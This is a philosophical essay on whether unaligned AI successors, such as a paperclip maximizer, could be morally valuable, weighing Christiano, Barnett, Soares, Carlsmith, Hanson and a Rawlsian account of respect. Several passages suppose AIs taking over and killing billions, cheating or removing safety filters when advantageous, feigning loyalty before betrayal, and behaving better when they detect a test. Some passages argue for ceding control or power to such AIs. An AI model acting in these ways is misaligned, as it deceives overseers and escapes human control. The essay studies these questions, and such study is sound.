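Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a harder comparison in his 2018 essay *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. An assistant that buys you apples because it thinks you like them is aligned in this sense, even if you prefer oranges. If AIs spread through the universe and achieve their goals, this could be good because they share our goals, or because they flourish on their own terms and we are happy for them. Christiano spends most of his time on the first possibility, but this essay is about the second.

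He calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and the future under an aligned AI scores 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to produce a future worth at least 90. The threshold is higher if extinction is worth more than 0, for instance because aliens who live well would eventually settle the galaxies we left empty. If extinction scores 30, the gamble is worth 93.

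Christiano guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover 25% of the expected value that we would lose by building unaligned AI, though he said that more thought might move this figure down to 0% or above 90%. Because 25% is an expected value, it could mean that any unaligned AI would lead to a future a quarter as good as an aligned AI would, which would fail his test badly. It could also mean that one unaligned AI in four would be as good as an aligned one and the other three would be worthless, in which case it would be very useful to know which ones were good.

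#### Children and corporations

Many people think we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. They admit that a paperclip maximizer would be a disappointment, but don't believe a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano suspects that they are comparing AIs to children, and says that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, though he doesn't put much trust in either comparison. Optimists imagine AIs spreading through space and making their own strange kind of art, but one can equally well imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same in pursuit of its own strange kind of profit. He allows that this might be morally valuable, but it certainly isn't obvious.

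Christiano also distinguishes whether an AI can suffer or benefit in a way that matters morally from whether we should be glad for it to get what it wants. People who sympathize with an AI tend to conflate the two. A toddler's welfare matters a great deal, for example, but that doesn't mean the toddler should run a hospital. Christiano worries that compassionate people will rightly argue that we should care about how AIs fare, and that their argument will seem to show that we should welcome whatever AIs do. Companies could make this worse by designing AIs to seem sympathetic. He imagines a PepsiCo-like AI that is better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster.

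The devoted maximizer that loves paperclips has the first property but not obviously the second. If it grieves when its paperclips rust, that gives us a reason to keep them dry, but not much reason to give it a galaxy.

#### The golden rule

Christiano's positive case begins with the golden rule. He wants to help people who are too poor ever to repay him, largely because he would have wanted their help if they had traded places. He feels the same about aliens, and would be uneasy if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri. If alignment were so difficult that insisting on it would seriously risk extinction, or an AI that nobody would be happy with, a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand the world to an utterly alien AI. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if that AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as we did.

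Real AIs don't come from that range, so he imagines one that does. We would simulate the Earth, restarting the simulation until evolution produced a civilization. When the simulated people were slightly less advanced than we are, we would show them the real world and give them control of it. If every civilization did this, each would lose its own world and gain someone else's. That seems better than each taking a 10% risk of extinction.

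Selfish civilizations would accept control without ever giving it to others. Christiano therefore proposes testing the simulated people first and giving control only to those who would have done the same for others. If one civilization in ten passes, we would have to run about ten simulations to find it. He adds that even a selfish civilization has some reason to cooperate, since it might be in a simulation and being tested. He calls the plan insane and hopelessly impractical, but offers it to show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. The remaining question is how many others would be.

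A paperclip maximizer would do poorly in this scheme. It would give its world to strangers only if it expected more paperclips as a result. Under a cruder golden rule, we would give others whatever we would want in their place, so we would start making paperclips immediately, because anyone in the maximizer's place would want them. Christiano's version favors agents who would be kind to us in turn, and humans already value kindness.

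One reader therefore objected that his good successors are aligned in a broader sense. If we would happily hand the universe to a simulated civilization, the reader argued, we must expect it to share the values we care about most. Plenty of people might welcome a strange and wonderful civilization, but hardly anyone would want a boring one. A judge-tied subjectivist, who ties value to the attitudes of whoever is judging, would agree with the objection.

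Another reader thought paperclips weren't so bad, since they would at least leave a permanent mark on the universe. He doubted that the values of his biological descendants in a million years would seem any less ridiculous to him. The first reader answered that a caveman would also find us ridiculous for not having caves or hunting, but only until he understood that houses are better shelter. We pursue what he wanted by means he couldn't have imagined, but nobody could show him that paperclips were a better way to get anything he wanted.

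Christiano concludes that we should still try hard to build aligned AI, with a good unaligned successor as the fallback, because aligned AI would leave us free to decide later what sort of successors we want.

### Barnett's case against the stereotype

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, is more sympathetic than Christiano to unaligned AIs. He asks how bad they would be according to total utilitarianism, which recommends whatever produces the most welfare, regardless of whose it is. Aligning an AI changes what it prefers but doesn't by itself make anyone's preferences more likely to be satisfied, since a capable AI will probably get what it wants either way. Total utilitarians therefore need another reason to think alignment is good.

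They might say that unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious. Barnett thinks this impression comes from picturing a paperclip maximizer, but he points out that a paperclip maximizer could be conscious and take satisfaction in each new paperclip. To Barnett, a man's desire for a luxury wristwatch seems no worthier in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but the man enjoys getting the watch, and the AI might enjoy getting the paperclip. Consciousness also may not be rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago.

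Utilitarians might also argue that aligned AIs would create more conscious beings on purpose, as some humans would like to, but very few humans are total utilitarians. People bring conscious creatures into existence mostly for food. Many also want to preserve wilderness, even where a data center full of happy minds might produce more welfare. Barnett expects the number of conscious AIs to depend mainly on whether conscious workers are cheaper than unconscious ones, which will be much the same whoever is in charge. He concludes that alignment might plausibly be neutral for a total utilitarian, but he thinks it is clearly good for the people alive today, who would rather not die.

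Barnett anticipates the reply that humans are certainly conscious, while unaligned AIs may have only, say, a 70% chance of being conscious, which would favor humans. He answers that AIs could also turn out to be more conscious than humans, or more utilitarian.

One commenter objected to Barnett's economics, arguing that most future minds won't be by-products of making goods for sale. The commenter expected people who have more than they can consume, and who reflect a great deal, to become more altruistic and create good lives deliberately, so it matters who does the reflecting. The commenter conceded that this isn't a clear and strong case that unaligned AI is worth less. In response to doubts about whether utilitarian values are peculiar to humans, Barnett said that this uncertainty was one of his main points.

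A remark Christiano had made in the discussion of his own essay seems more damaging. He wrote that even if an AI wants objects that happen to be conscious and have good experiences, we shouldn't expect very much good experience, because nobody is aiming at it. If he is right, a civilization that cared even slightly about good experiences could easily produce more of them than one that produced them by accident. Barnett's estimate of neutrality would then depend on neither civilization caring about good experiences.

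The wristwatch comparison also supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. If there is something to be glad about when the man gets his wristwatch, it is that he is happy or has what he wanted. Nobody thinks his desire makes the wristwatch good for everyone. Likewise, if there is something to be glad about when conscious AIs get their paperclips, it is that the AIs are happy or have what they wanted, and their desire doesn't make paperclips good for everyone.

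### Is cosmopolitanism a narrow target?

Yudkowsky's *Value Is Fragile* argues that cosmopolitans have much more to lose than they realize. He writes that a future that doesn't inherit human values reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". There is more than one human value whose loss alone would ruin everything. If successors kept every human value except the dislike of boredom, they might replay one perfect experience forever. If they kept everything except concern for contact with reality, they might put everyone in experience machines. If they lost only consciousness, there would be nobody to enjoy the future.

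Carlsmith reconstructs a general argument for this from a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it their target. Suppose a baker judges desserts by their sweetness. This may well work for ordinary desserts, but if he searches every possible substance for the sweetest one, he will end up with a white powder that nobody wants to eat. Similarly, a slightly wrong set of values can agree with the right set in every case anyone has met, but an extremely powerful agent searches far beyond those cases. If the two sets of values are unrelated in those unfamiliar cases, the outcome that scores best by the wrong set will be, by the right one, about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is very dull.

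Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that every small difference is fatal. He cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific. He also notes that the argument doesn't mention machines. Some of his friends would be happy with experience machines, or with a single bliss repeated forever. If they kept these views after reflection, they would apparently be paperclip maximizers relative to Yudkowsky, and two people with slightly different theories of perfect pleasure would be paperclip maximizers relative to each other. Carlsmith expects many humans would do far better than paperclips if they had such power, but whatever makes him optimistic about them might apply to some AIs too.

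In 2023, Nate Soares, of the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, told cosmopolitans that he will count the future as a win if it is full of weird artificial minds having their own sort of fun, in ways he can barely understand. He likes vanilla ice cream but has no wish to make AIs like it. People also have broader desires, such as for everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and for aliens to get whatever satisfies aliens. Soares thinks cosmopolitans take it for granted that an intelligent machine will share these broader desires, because they are so inclusive. He replies that they are still human desires, and that most possible goals don't include them. We may think fondly of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, he writes, but this doesn't make her think fondly of us.

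This seems right, and it ought to trouble a cosmopolitan, who cares about the aims of all kinds of creatures, more than anyone. If a paperclip maximizer takes over, one agent gets everything it wants and all the varied minds that might have flourished get nothing. The cosmopolitan therefore has a particularly strong reason to stop an agent that doesn't care about others' aims from taking over the universe. She can wish the maximizer well and still keep it confined.

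None of this requires the bridge premise. A subjectivist about reasons can say that cosmopolitan concern, like any other kind of benevolence, gives reasons to those who have it.

### How much kindness is enough?

Christiano accepted Soares's narrow claim that cosmopolitan values aren't guaranteed, but objected to the impression Soares gave that AIs would care so little about humans that they would use them for their atoms. He argued that humans care slightly about what even powerless creatures want, and wouldn't kill all the cows for a trivial gain. He estimated that humanity would use well over a millionth of its resources to protect the preferences of any weak agents that exist. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI would use less than a trillionth. He thought it strange to be so confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans, since humans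 are the only example we have of such an intelligent mind.

Even a trillionth of the reachable universe would include a great many stars. Soares agreed that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent that much on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would find the right way. It might grant people's wishes literally, so that only the most careful people survived. It would also have to decide whether a baby's preferences require it to let the baby grow up. Humans don't simply defer to other creatures' preferences either. If giving all the fish what they want cost five dollars, Soares might pay, but he would rather spend the money on helping them develop until they understood friendship.

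Christiano replied that ordinary people who found that someone hated their help would try another way of helping, and that avoiding murder doesn't require a perfect theory of what someone wants. The exchange moved Soares slightly toward thinking that an AI might keep humans around and warp them, though he didn't find this comforting. Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty. Christiano conceded that it might, and said he had disputed only the claim that it would be indifferent. He still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

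He also told Soares that Hanson and Sutton have a better argument than the one Soares attributes to them. In Christiano's version, the argument doesn't depend on AIs being cosmopolitan. Humans and AIs will probably want different things, and humans would prefer the future that humans choose. But we shouldn't make enormous sacrifices or keep a society of slaves to secure that future, since we wouldn't want AIs to do that to us. We have also benefited from earlier changes in values that our ancestors would sometimes have prevented. Sutton agreed, when Christiano once asked him, that other things being equal, it would be better to hand the future to uploaded humans than to powerful AIs.

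On this account, the paperclip maximizer weakens our sympathy only because it is so sterile. Christiano suggests letting "paperclip" stand for something weird that means nothing to us but comes from the same sort of messy process that gave humans their arbitrary desires. He then feels again that we could have been in the AI's position and it in ours, and that we should treat it decently.

It is less clear whether that feeling should extend to the AI's goal. A woman can accept that she loves music only because of accidents of evolution and upbringing, and still love it. Learning that a machine loves paperclips because of similar accidents gives her a reason to be modest about her own tastes, and perhaps to treat the machine fairly, but it doesn't make her like paperclips.

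### How realistic is the paperclip maximizer?

Barnett doubts that real AIs will resemble the stereotype, because developers train them largely on human writing. He expects their preferences to be similar, though not identical, to those in that writing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue the opposite in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection shaped humans to seek calories and offspring, and it would have been hard to predict that they would end up wanting sucralose and sex with contraception. They say it will be just as hard to predict what an AI will want from what developers train it to do, and that whatever it wants will have little to do with happy, free people. They also think that few possible minds have joy and wonder, and that a machine is unlikely to have them unless somebody deliberately builds them in.

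Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that these arguments prove far too much, because culture and natural selection will change our biological descendants too. If nobody can predict what a mind will want after such a process, and if joy is rare, we should expect our own great-great-grandchildren to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker than themselves. Hanson doubts that joy is rare, that training reveals nothing about what an AI will want later, and that people will lose all influence over AIs after an early stage. Some readers objected that AIs will change faster, but he doesn't see why elapsed time should matter rather than how much happens to the creatures involved.

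The comparison with grandchildren shows that change alone isn't the problem. But we know a good deal about how human children turn out, and they inherit human brains and bodies even when they reject everything their parents believe, while an AI might inherit only human writing. Hanson is right that such differences are matters of degree, but we need to know how large they are.

In the discussion of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argues that the sucralose example was predictable. Evolution gives animals imperfect detectors for useful things such as sugar, so some new substance was bound to set one off. Researchers might therefore be able to predict how an AI's training will misfire. Erich Grunewald answers that this works for sweeteners but not for peacocks' tails, and that nobody could have derived chess, monasticism or poetry from natural selection. His point also bears on AI successors, because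 if he is right, selection for reproduction alone can produce goals that are both unpredictable and wonderful, at least to the creatures who have them.

Another participant quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI development to breeding dogs. Breeders have selected dogs for friendliness rather than selfishness, and so far developers and customers have mostly done the same with AIs. Boudry's test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction, and he observes that humans still decide which AIs to develop and release. The comparison is reasonable as long as that remains true. Teslo reports that people in San Francisco now discuss self-improving AIs, with each generation building the next, as perhaps only months away. Such AIs would be more like house cats, which mostly choose their own mates.

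Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than any of them and denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. These models learn statistical patterns from human text, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. He thinks they need those values to be intelligent. A realistic situation contains so many interacting variables that no physical computer could work out all the outcomes of each action, so a machine that tried to score every possible future by its number of paperclips would never finish. A mind must therefore have some sense of what is relevant before it can begin.

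This is a good reason not to expect a machine that computes the best possible action. But people who want to be rich can't calculate every future either, and they get by with rough methods. A maximizer could do the same. It might learn from human writing what is relevant to factories and governments, and apply that knowledge to paperclips.

Heylighen's other main claim, that language models have no goals of their own, complicates the cosmopolitan picture. He argues that living things have values because they must constantly maintain themselves or die, whereas language models take their goals from whoever is using them. He concludes that the models want neither survival nor power, and can't suffer. If he is right, they are unlikely to turn on us, but they also want nothing for themselves, so Sutton's proud parents would have nothing to celebrate. Successors of the kind Hanson and Sutton imagine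 would have to be more like organisms than Heylighen thinks today's models are.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers the possibility that current AIs behave well because of a tangle of alien drives, which would make it harder to predict what they would do in unfamiliar cases. Still, the essay offers some reassurance, based on how well developers have aligned existing systems and how well machine learning in general copes with situations unlike those in training. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI would do with a galaxy, because no AI has yet been in that position.

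Current methods are unlikely to produce a machine whose only final goal is making paperclips, but it is harder to rule out something that humans would find equally pointless. PepsiCo knows a lot about what people enjoy and employs many people who love their children, yet an automated PepsiCo might fill space with something very dull. A successor could also understand human values without sharing them, as a successful con man does.

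### If no real AI would want paperclips

If the optimists are right and our successors love puzzles, gardens and one another, most people would find it easy to be glad for them. That would settle a practical worry, but it wouldn't show that wanting something makes it valuable, because we already like puzzles, gardens and friendship. To test whether the successors' wanting adds any value, we have to imagine successors who want something we don't care about.

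If Barnett's conscious paperclip makers have friendships, jokes and long, happy lives, and paperclips are what they all live for, a cosmopolitan may well hope that they thrive. But if they had loved staples instead and had filled their galaxy with those, it is hard to believe that the universe would have been any worse for the lack of paperclips. On a theory that counts satisfied goals, however it scores them, it would be no worse, because each civilization would have got what it wanted. Someone who cares only about the joy and the friendships would reach the same conclusion, since those would be unchanged. To tell the two views apart, we would have to deceive the makers with holograms, as in the case of the devoted maximizer.

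Soares would be delighted if we created AIs that made the difference between an empty art gallery and one with someone in it to appreciate the art. If an unconscious civilization inherited our museums and dusted the paintings forever, we would approve of its goals, but many people would still find it a sad successor. The paperclip makers have plenty of feeling but a goal we don't share. If we had to choose one of the two as our successors, many of us would probably pick the paperclip makers, which suggests that the strangeness of its goal is not what bothers people most about the original machine.

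How likely either civilization is matters to anyone deciding what to build, but a critic of subjectivism only needs them to be possible. The critic still can't use the maximizer's dullness to show that we have no reason to care about other kinds of AI successors.

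## Respecting an agent without valuing its goal

People often defend someone's right to pursue a goal they consider a waste of time. A man who finds golf ridiculous may still be angry when a developer tries to cheat the local golf club out of its land. If this attitude also makes sense toward machines, an agent's goals can give others reasons to treat it in certain ways without making what it aims for good.

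### Three responses to another agent's goal

Suppose Max's neighbor Ruth is building a model of Chartres Cathedral out of matchsticks. Max could adopt her goal, so that he too wants the model to exist for its own sake. He could give some weight to whether she achieves it, which means having some reason to help her because she wants the model. Or he could leave her free to pursue her goal, which only requires him not to interfere.

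The differences become clear if Ruth loses interest in the cathedral and takes up the trombone. If Max adopted her goal, he will be disappointed and may finish the model himself. If he gave weight to what she wanted, he no longer has a reason to collect matchsticks, but he has some reason to drive her to trombone lessons. If he was only leaving her free to do what she wanted, he can go on doing so.

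The woman outside the shed has the same options. She has adopted the maximizer's goal if she would keep bending wire into paperclips after the machine broke down. She gives its goal weight if she pushes the spool under the door because the machine wants it, and she leaves the machine free if she just doesn't take away the wire it has. She wants paperclips for their own sake only in the first case. Most of what decent people do for others with odd goals falls under the other two cases.

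Carlsmith rejects preference utilitarianism, which rests entirely on giving weight to the satisfaction of preferences. But he thinks other agents' preferences still count for something. If aliens don't want us to kill them, he takes that alone as some reason not to. He would also help them on their own terms when that meant giving up little, and he wouldn't enslave them. He calls this being nice, and it doesn't require him to want what the aliens want. He hopes humans can be the sort of agents that aliens wouldn't fear if the aliens learned they were about to create us. Christiano's golden rule is similar, but it concerns whom to put in charge rather than how to treat agents we live alongside.

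### The neighbors who like paperclips

Carlsmith imagines a society much like ours with one additional group, the humans who like paperclips. The group appeared in the 1960s and has grown ever since. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to use their own money to make paperclips. They fill their backyards and garages with neat stacks of boxes, and the richest own warehouses.

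By ordinary liberal standards, respecting an agent without valuing its goal isn't a problem. People listen to noise music, collect stamps or watch bad television drunk, and nobody thinks their neighbors may break in and make them stop. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a preference about what others do with what is properly theirs. A utilitarian may have many such preferences, such as wanting the person watching television to listen to Mozart instead because he might get more pleasure from it.

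One reader of Carlsmith's essay complained that paperclips make strange values look worse than they usually are. Outsiders can often see some beauty in a stamp collection or in music they don't enjoy, and an AI with alien tastes might likewise make things we could admire. That seems likely, but paperclips are a better test of tolerance because we see nothing in them to admire, and someone who tolerates only what she can admire is giving weight to her own tastes rather than someone else's.

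The example also separates two worries about the original maximizer. One is that it will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments, and the other is that it will use the future for something worthless. The first has little to do with paperclips. A machine that wanted only to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible would also take human bodies apart, because it could make more pleasure from the same atoms. People may defend themselves against either machine with more force than anyone may use against a hobbyist.

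Carlsmith applies this to a whole civilization. He imagines someone who wakes up among peaceful paperclip makers who don't suffer but aren't very happy either, and who is strong enough to take over. He thinks she should mostly leave them alone, and perhaps escape to another planet, even though she likes fun much more than paperclips. It would be different if they were torturing their children. Parents aren't allowed to do that even in their own living rooms, and he expects that people who can create conscious minds on a home computer won't be entitled to abuse them either.

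These exceptions make the position less neutral than it may seem. Tailcalled, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, points out that adults also override children's wishes when they vaccinate them or send them to school. We distinguish vaccination and schooling from abuse by their effects on the child, so we need some view about what is good or bad for children to say which boundaries matter. Carlsmith accepts that liberalism involves taking a stand on such things. Max can leave Ruth's cathedral alone without deciding what it is worth, but he needs some views about value to decide what to tolerate in general.

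### If the neighbors come to own most of the future

In the second half of the thought experiment, the humans who like paperclips are smarter, more productive and better organized than everyone else. Their work makes other people richer and healthier. They trade honestly, have large families and gradually acquire most of the capital and political influence without breaking a law. Carlsmith stipulates that they will never turn on anyone. People with other interests will always have secure backyards that are enormous by present standards. But most of the resources in reachable space, which he puts at roughly twenty billion galaxies, will become paperclips.

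Carlsmith considers this "a catastrophic waste of potential". He also thinks it is a very different kind of bad outcome from somebody killing everyone else and taking their property, and that it doesn't justify the same kind of response.

These judgments are consistent, because one is about how good the outcome is and the other is about what people may do to prevent it. For example, a voter can believe that the winning party will ruin the country and still refuse to stuff the ballot boxes.

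Carlsmith thinks those who prefer joy and beauty to paperclips may compete with the paperclip makers as hard as they like, as long as they don't attack them. He compares the situation to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land. A legislature might also decide in advance that no group can settle more than a certain share of space. Nobody owns the distant galaxies yet, so a limit wouldn't rob the paperclip makers, just as a national park doesn't rob people who would have liked to mine there.

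The difficulty returns if all peaceful methods fail. Many people who believe in rights also think a big enough disaster can justify violating them, and Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the value at stake could easily exceed any such threshold. To remain tolerant, he could say that no amount of waste can justify attacking peaceful people, although saving enough lives might. This principle is believable when the waste is a rich man's yachts but harder to believe when it is twenty billion galaxies. However, someone who rejects the principle must accept that a sufficiently ambitious lover of joy may attack her neighbors too.

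His verdict also limits how much weight he can give to other agents' preferences. The paperclip makers badly want paperclips, and there may eventually be trillions of these agents. If each satisfied preference added a fixed amount to the value of the future, a future full of paperclips might be splendid rather than a waste. Carlsmith can reply that their preferences give him a reason to be considerate, which he satisfies by giving them a generous share, but no reason to fill the future with paperclips.

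Carlsmith admits that tolerance isn't enough for a good future. Everyone could obey the law and respect property while love, joy and even consciousness gradually disappeared. To prevent that, some of those who care about these things must have enough power to preserve them.

### Should the machines get a share?

Anyone who designs a powerful AI has to decide how much power to give agents with different values. Yudkowsky once proposed that such an AI should do what humans would want if they were idealized, to the extent that they would agree. He thought fairness required the programmers to include all of humanity, not just themselves. Carlsmith argues that if we already share the world with AIs that matter morally, the same considerations probably require us to include them too.

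Wei Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, would wait before giving AIs a share of power. If our descendants study moral philosophy for millions of years and conclude that AIs deserve a share, they can hand it over then, but if they have already given it away and conclude the opposite, they may be unable to get it back. Carlsmith answers that the programmers could use the same argument to keep all the power from the rest of humanity until they had worked out whether to share it. Wei Dai sees a difference, because other people already have power and would resist losing it, whereas Carlsmith proposes to give AIs power they lack. Wei Dai also distrusts small groups that try to settle morality by themselves.

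This is a reasonable argument for being cautious about giving power to a new machine, but it doesn't apply to the humans who like paperclips. They earned what they own, so taking it to keep our options open would be confiscation.

### Respect without consciousness

Those neighbors are conscious, and it is easier to tolerate a strange hobby when somebody enjoys it. Carlsmith remains uncertain, but says he is unusually open to extending respect to agents that aren't conscious, partly because he doubts our present concept of consciousness will survive scrutiny. If it turns out like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, we would regret having denied someone rights for lacking it. *The stakes of AI moral status* makes the related point that people who deny that consciousness exists, at least as we usually understand it, can still hate stubbing their toes and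 object to torture.

Another reason is a version of the golden rule. Aliens might care about some feature that their minds have and ours lack, and therefore decide that they could do as they liked with us. We would think they should have paid more attention to what we were trying to do.

When Carlsmith chooses what to create with his own resources, he is happy to focus on consciousness, or whatever related thing turns out to matter, but he is less willing to make it a condition for respecting what others do with theirs. He could therefore decline to build a civilization of unconscious paperclip makers and still hesitate to destroy one he came across. A subjectivist who thinks a goal makes things valuable only if it involves felt caring could say the same, because that requirement doesn't determine which agents to leave alone.

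If consciousness isn't required, something else has to separate agents from thermostats. Carlsmith tentatively suggests a combination of agency, cognitive sophistication and whether the agent would have been a good cooperation partner in other circumstances. The bare maximizer certainly has the first two.

### A coalition that excludes the maximizer

In *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, Pumo looks for a value that conscious and unconscious agents could share, so that a proposed coalition between them would rest on more than a fragile treaty. Pumo and Carter acknowledge that the essay is extremely speculative. Pumo proposes agency, which from an individual's point of view means having choices. More options help almost any agent get what it wants, whether or not it feels anything. The goal is to increase the agency of the whole system, which one agent can do by opening up possibilities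 for others.

Pumo still treats the hostile paperclip maximizer as a special case. The objection is that it would maximize paperclips no matter how much this harmed everyone else's agency, not that it wants paperclips. Pumo considers such a machine worse than a rock, because a rock does no harm, and thinks the machine's intelligence makes it worse still. The ideal solution would be to remove the drive to maximize and save the rest of its mind. If that were impossible, the coalition could destroy the whole machine to protect others.

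This explains how someone can respect strange agents in general and still oppose the maximizer. It doesn't show that paperclips are a bad goal, because a machine determined to fill the universe with pleasure or cathedrals would threaten everyone's agency just as much. The coalition could also admit an agent that made paperclips in its own backyard and let others do as they pleased. The coalition's members wouldn't have to value those paperclips, just as Max doesn't value Ruth's cathedral.

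The humans who like paperclips are harder for Pumo to classify. They attack nobody, but they turn most of the universe into something that leaves very few possibilities open, and Pumo objects to that as well as to violence. Pumo jokes in a footnote that the system as a whole doesn't hate paperclips, but that "they are made of atoms that it could use to create more possibilities". This raises a serious problem, because if the coalition aims to maximize agency, it may also want to break into a peaceful collector's backyard and put the wire to better use. Carlsmith's neighbors would then be less safe with the coalition than with people who wanted less from them.

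Any coalition of this kind would also have to deal with copying. A commenter on Carlsmith, tailcalled, worries that someone could mass-produce the simplest entity that qualifies for protection until the copies' combined claims overwhelmed everyone else's. Pumo replies in effect that agency doesn't add up like this, since a trillion human cells in separate boxes don't have the agency of one human. Pumo also argues that an agent that is easy to copy counts for less individually when we have to decide whom to save. That makes sense, because losing one of many identical copies destroys less than losing the only one. But it is a less convincing reason to give each copy a smaller vote, because we don't think identical twins should get half a vote each.

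### Rawls's two moral powers

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) gives a more exact account of what earns respect. It starts from Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, where he looks for principles of justice that people with very different religions and philosophies could all accept. His conception of a person therefore avoids disputed claims about the mind. He counts someone as a full and equal member of society if they have two "moral powers" to the degree that social cooperation requires.

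The first power is the capacity for a sense of justice, which involves understanding and applying principles of justice and having an effective desire to act from them, not merely in accordance with them. The second is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. A person needs the first power to offer others fair terms and the second to have ends for fair terms to protect.

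Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an unconscious AI could have both of Rawls's moral powers. To have a conception of the good, an agent seems to need to describe its aims, reconsider them and act on them, none of which obviously involves feeling. Rawls also doesn't require a conception of the good to mention feelings. An artist, for example, may live entirely for her work and not care whether it makes her happy.

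The first power looks more difficult, because acting from justice seems to require the right inner motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls distinguishes acting from justice from merely complying with it. He wants to exclude people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and will abandon them once the balance of power shifts. The problem with these people as fellow citizens is how easily they would stop complying, not how they feel when they comply. An AI that kept to fair terms in all circumstances, even when it could gain by cheating, would have the reliability that Rawls needs. Researchers could test this by simulating votes in which the AI is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, although a clever system might notice the test and behave better than usual.

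Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think today's AI systems have either power, and they expect a system to acquire them only if developers deliberately design it to. But they think it would be wrong to also require consciousness. In one of their examples, humans and unconscious AIs with both powers have worked together for years, and the AIs have followed every rule. When it's time to divide what they have produced, the humans say the AIs will get nothing because they have no feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't see how anyone could justify these terms to the AIs. A dishwasher also contributes, but unlike these AIs, it has no conception of the good that a share would help it pursue.

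They also imagine that an AI with both powers gains as much feeling as a shrimp. It would be strange if this tiny change raised its moral standing from that of a chair to that of a full citizen. Requiring as much feeling as a typical human has would be worse, because it would lower the standing of people whose capacity for pleasure is unusually weak.

Rawls's theory offers a way to respect an agent without judging that its goal is good. A person can claim a fair share of the things useful for almost any plan of life, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income. The claim doesn't depend on whether the plan is admirable, and it doesn't grow with the strength of the person's desires. Rawls expects people to adjust their aims to the share they can fairly count on. Someone who would give up everything for one more paperclip therefore gets no more than someone with a mild interest in stamps,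 and nobody has to measure how much either of them cares.

### Could a maximizer have a sense of justice?

A paperclip maximizer could understand principles of justice and might apply them better than most judges. It could keep its promises for centuries if that led to more paperclips. But it would have no desire to act justly for the sake of justice, because paperclips are its only final goal. It would cheat if doing so produced even one more paperclip overall, which makes it the kind of strategic partner that Rawls wants to exclude.

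This is true of all four versions of the machine. The reflective maximizer endorses its goal and the devoted maximizer loves its paperclips, but neither cares about being fair. It is also doubtful that any of the four has the second power. They pursue a goal very effectively, but they would revise it only to make more paperclips, which is not what we usually mean by reconsidering how to live.

A paperclip maximizer might acquire a sense of justice to win the trust of trading partners. If it gave itself a real commitment to fairness, it would have two final goals and would no longer strictly be a paperclip maximizer. It would be more like one of Carlsmith's neighbors, and people would have much the same reasons to respect it.

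Its makers could instead install a filter that blocks every unjust plan. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention such software as one thing that might do for an AI what moral motivation does for humans. But if the maximizer would remove the filter at the first opportunity, the filter is more like a prison guard than a conscience. If it would keep the filter even when removing it meant more paperclips, it is guided by something other than paperclips.

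An agent without the two powers may still have a claim on us. Rawls places animals outside the scope of justice but thinks we owe them compassion. The devoted maximizer can grieve, so the woman outside the shed has a reason not to torment it by straightening its paperclips. The bare maximizer has no feelings to hurt and no sense of justice, so it is hard to see what she could owe it on Rawls's account. Carlsmith's form of niceness is more generous, because it gives some weight to what an agent wants even if the agent would never do the same for her.

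### Does respect just follow bargaining power?

Critics can object that respecting an agent in this way has more to do with power than with value. Rawls thinks people need principles of justice when they are similar enough in strength that none can dominate the rest, and when resources are neither so plentiful nor so scarce that cooperation is pointless. Liberal tolerance is useful in such conditions because fighting is so destructive. If that is why we should respect other agents, we have an excellent reason to respect a powerful maximizer but none to respect a harmless one.

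AI may also change the conditions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that artificial persons could copy themselves, work much faster than humans and live indefinitely on electricity. They recall Aristotle's remark that gods don't need to live in a city, and wonder whether artificial persons would need to. Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, adds that a human who wants allies has to be charming or share the gains, while an AI can run more copies of itself. Few humans pretend to be loyal for years and then betray their friends as soon as it benefits them, but AIs may be more patient.

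The best reply is that people's reasons for following a practice now can differ from the reasons it arose. Friendship may exist because friends were useful to our ancestors, but someone who drops her friends when they fall ill has misunderstood friendship. Carlsmith also thinks the usefulness of cooperation helped shape our concern for others, and that we now value niceness for its own sake. He suggests asking who would have been a good partner in other circumstances, which protects agents too weak to bargain. Rawls doesn't make a person's fair share depend on how much they produce, either.

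Carlsmith's test needs some refinement, because nearly anyone is a good partner in *some* circumstances. Even the bare maximizer would trade honestly if it were weak and being watched. A stricter test is whether an agent would still treat others fairly if it had the upper hand. The maximizer fails this test however strong or weak it is, while a helpless AI with a sense of justice passes. Respect based on this test depends on how an agent would use power, not on how much it has. As with ordinary tolerance, it doesn't depend on the value of the agent's goal.

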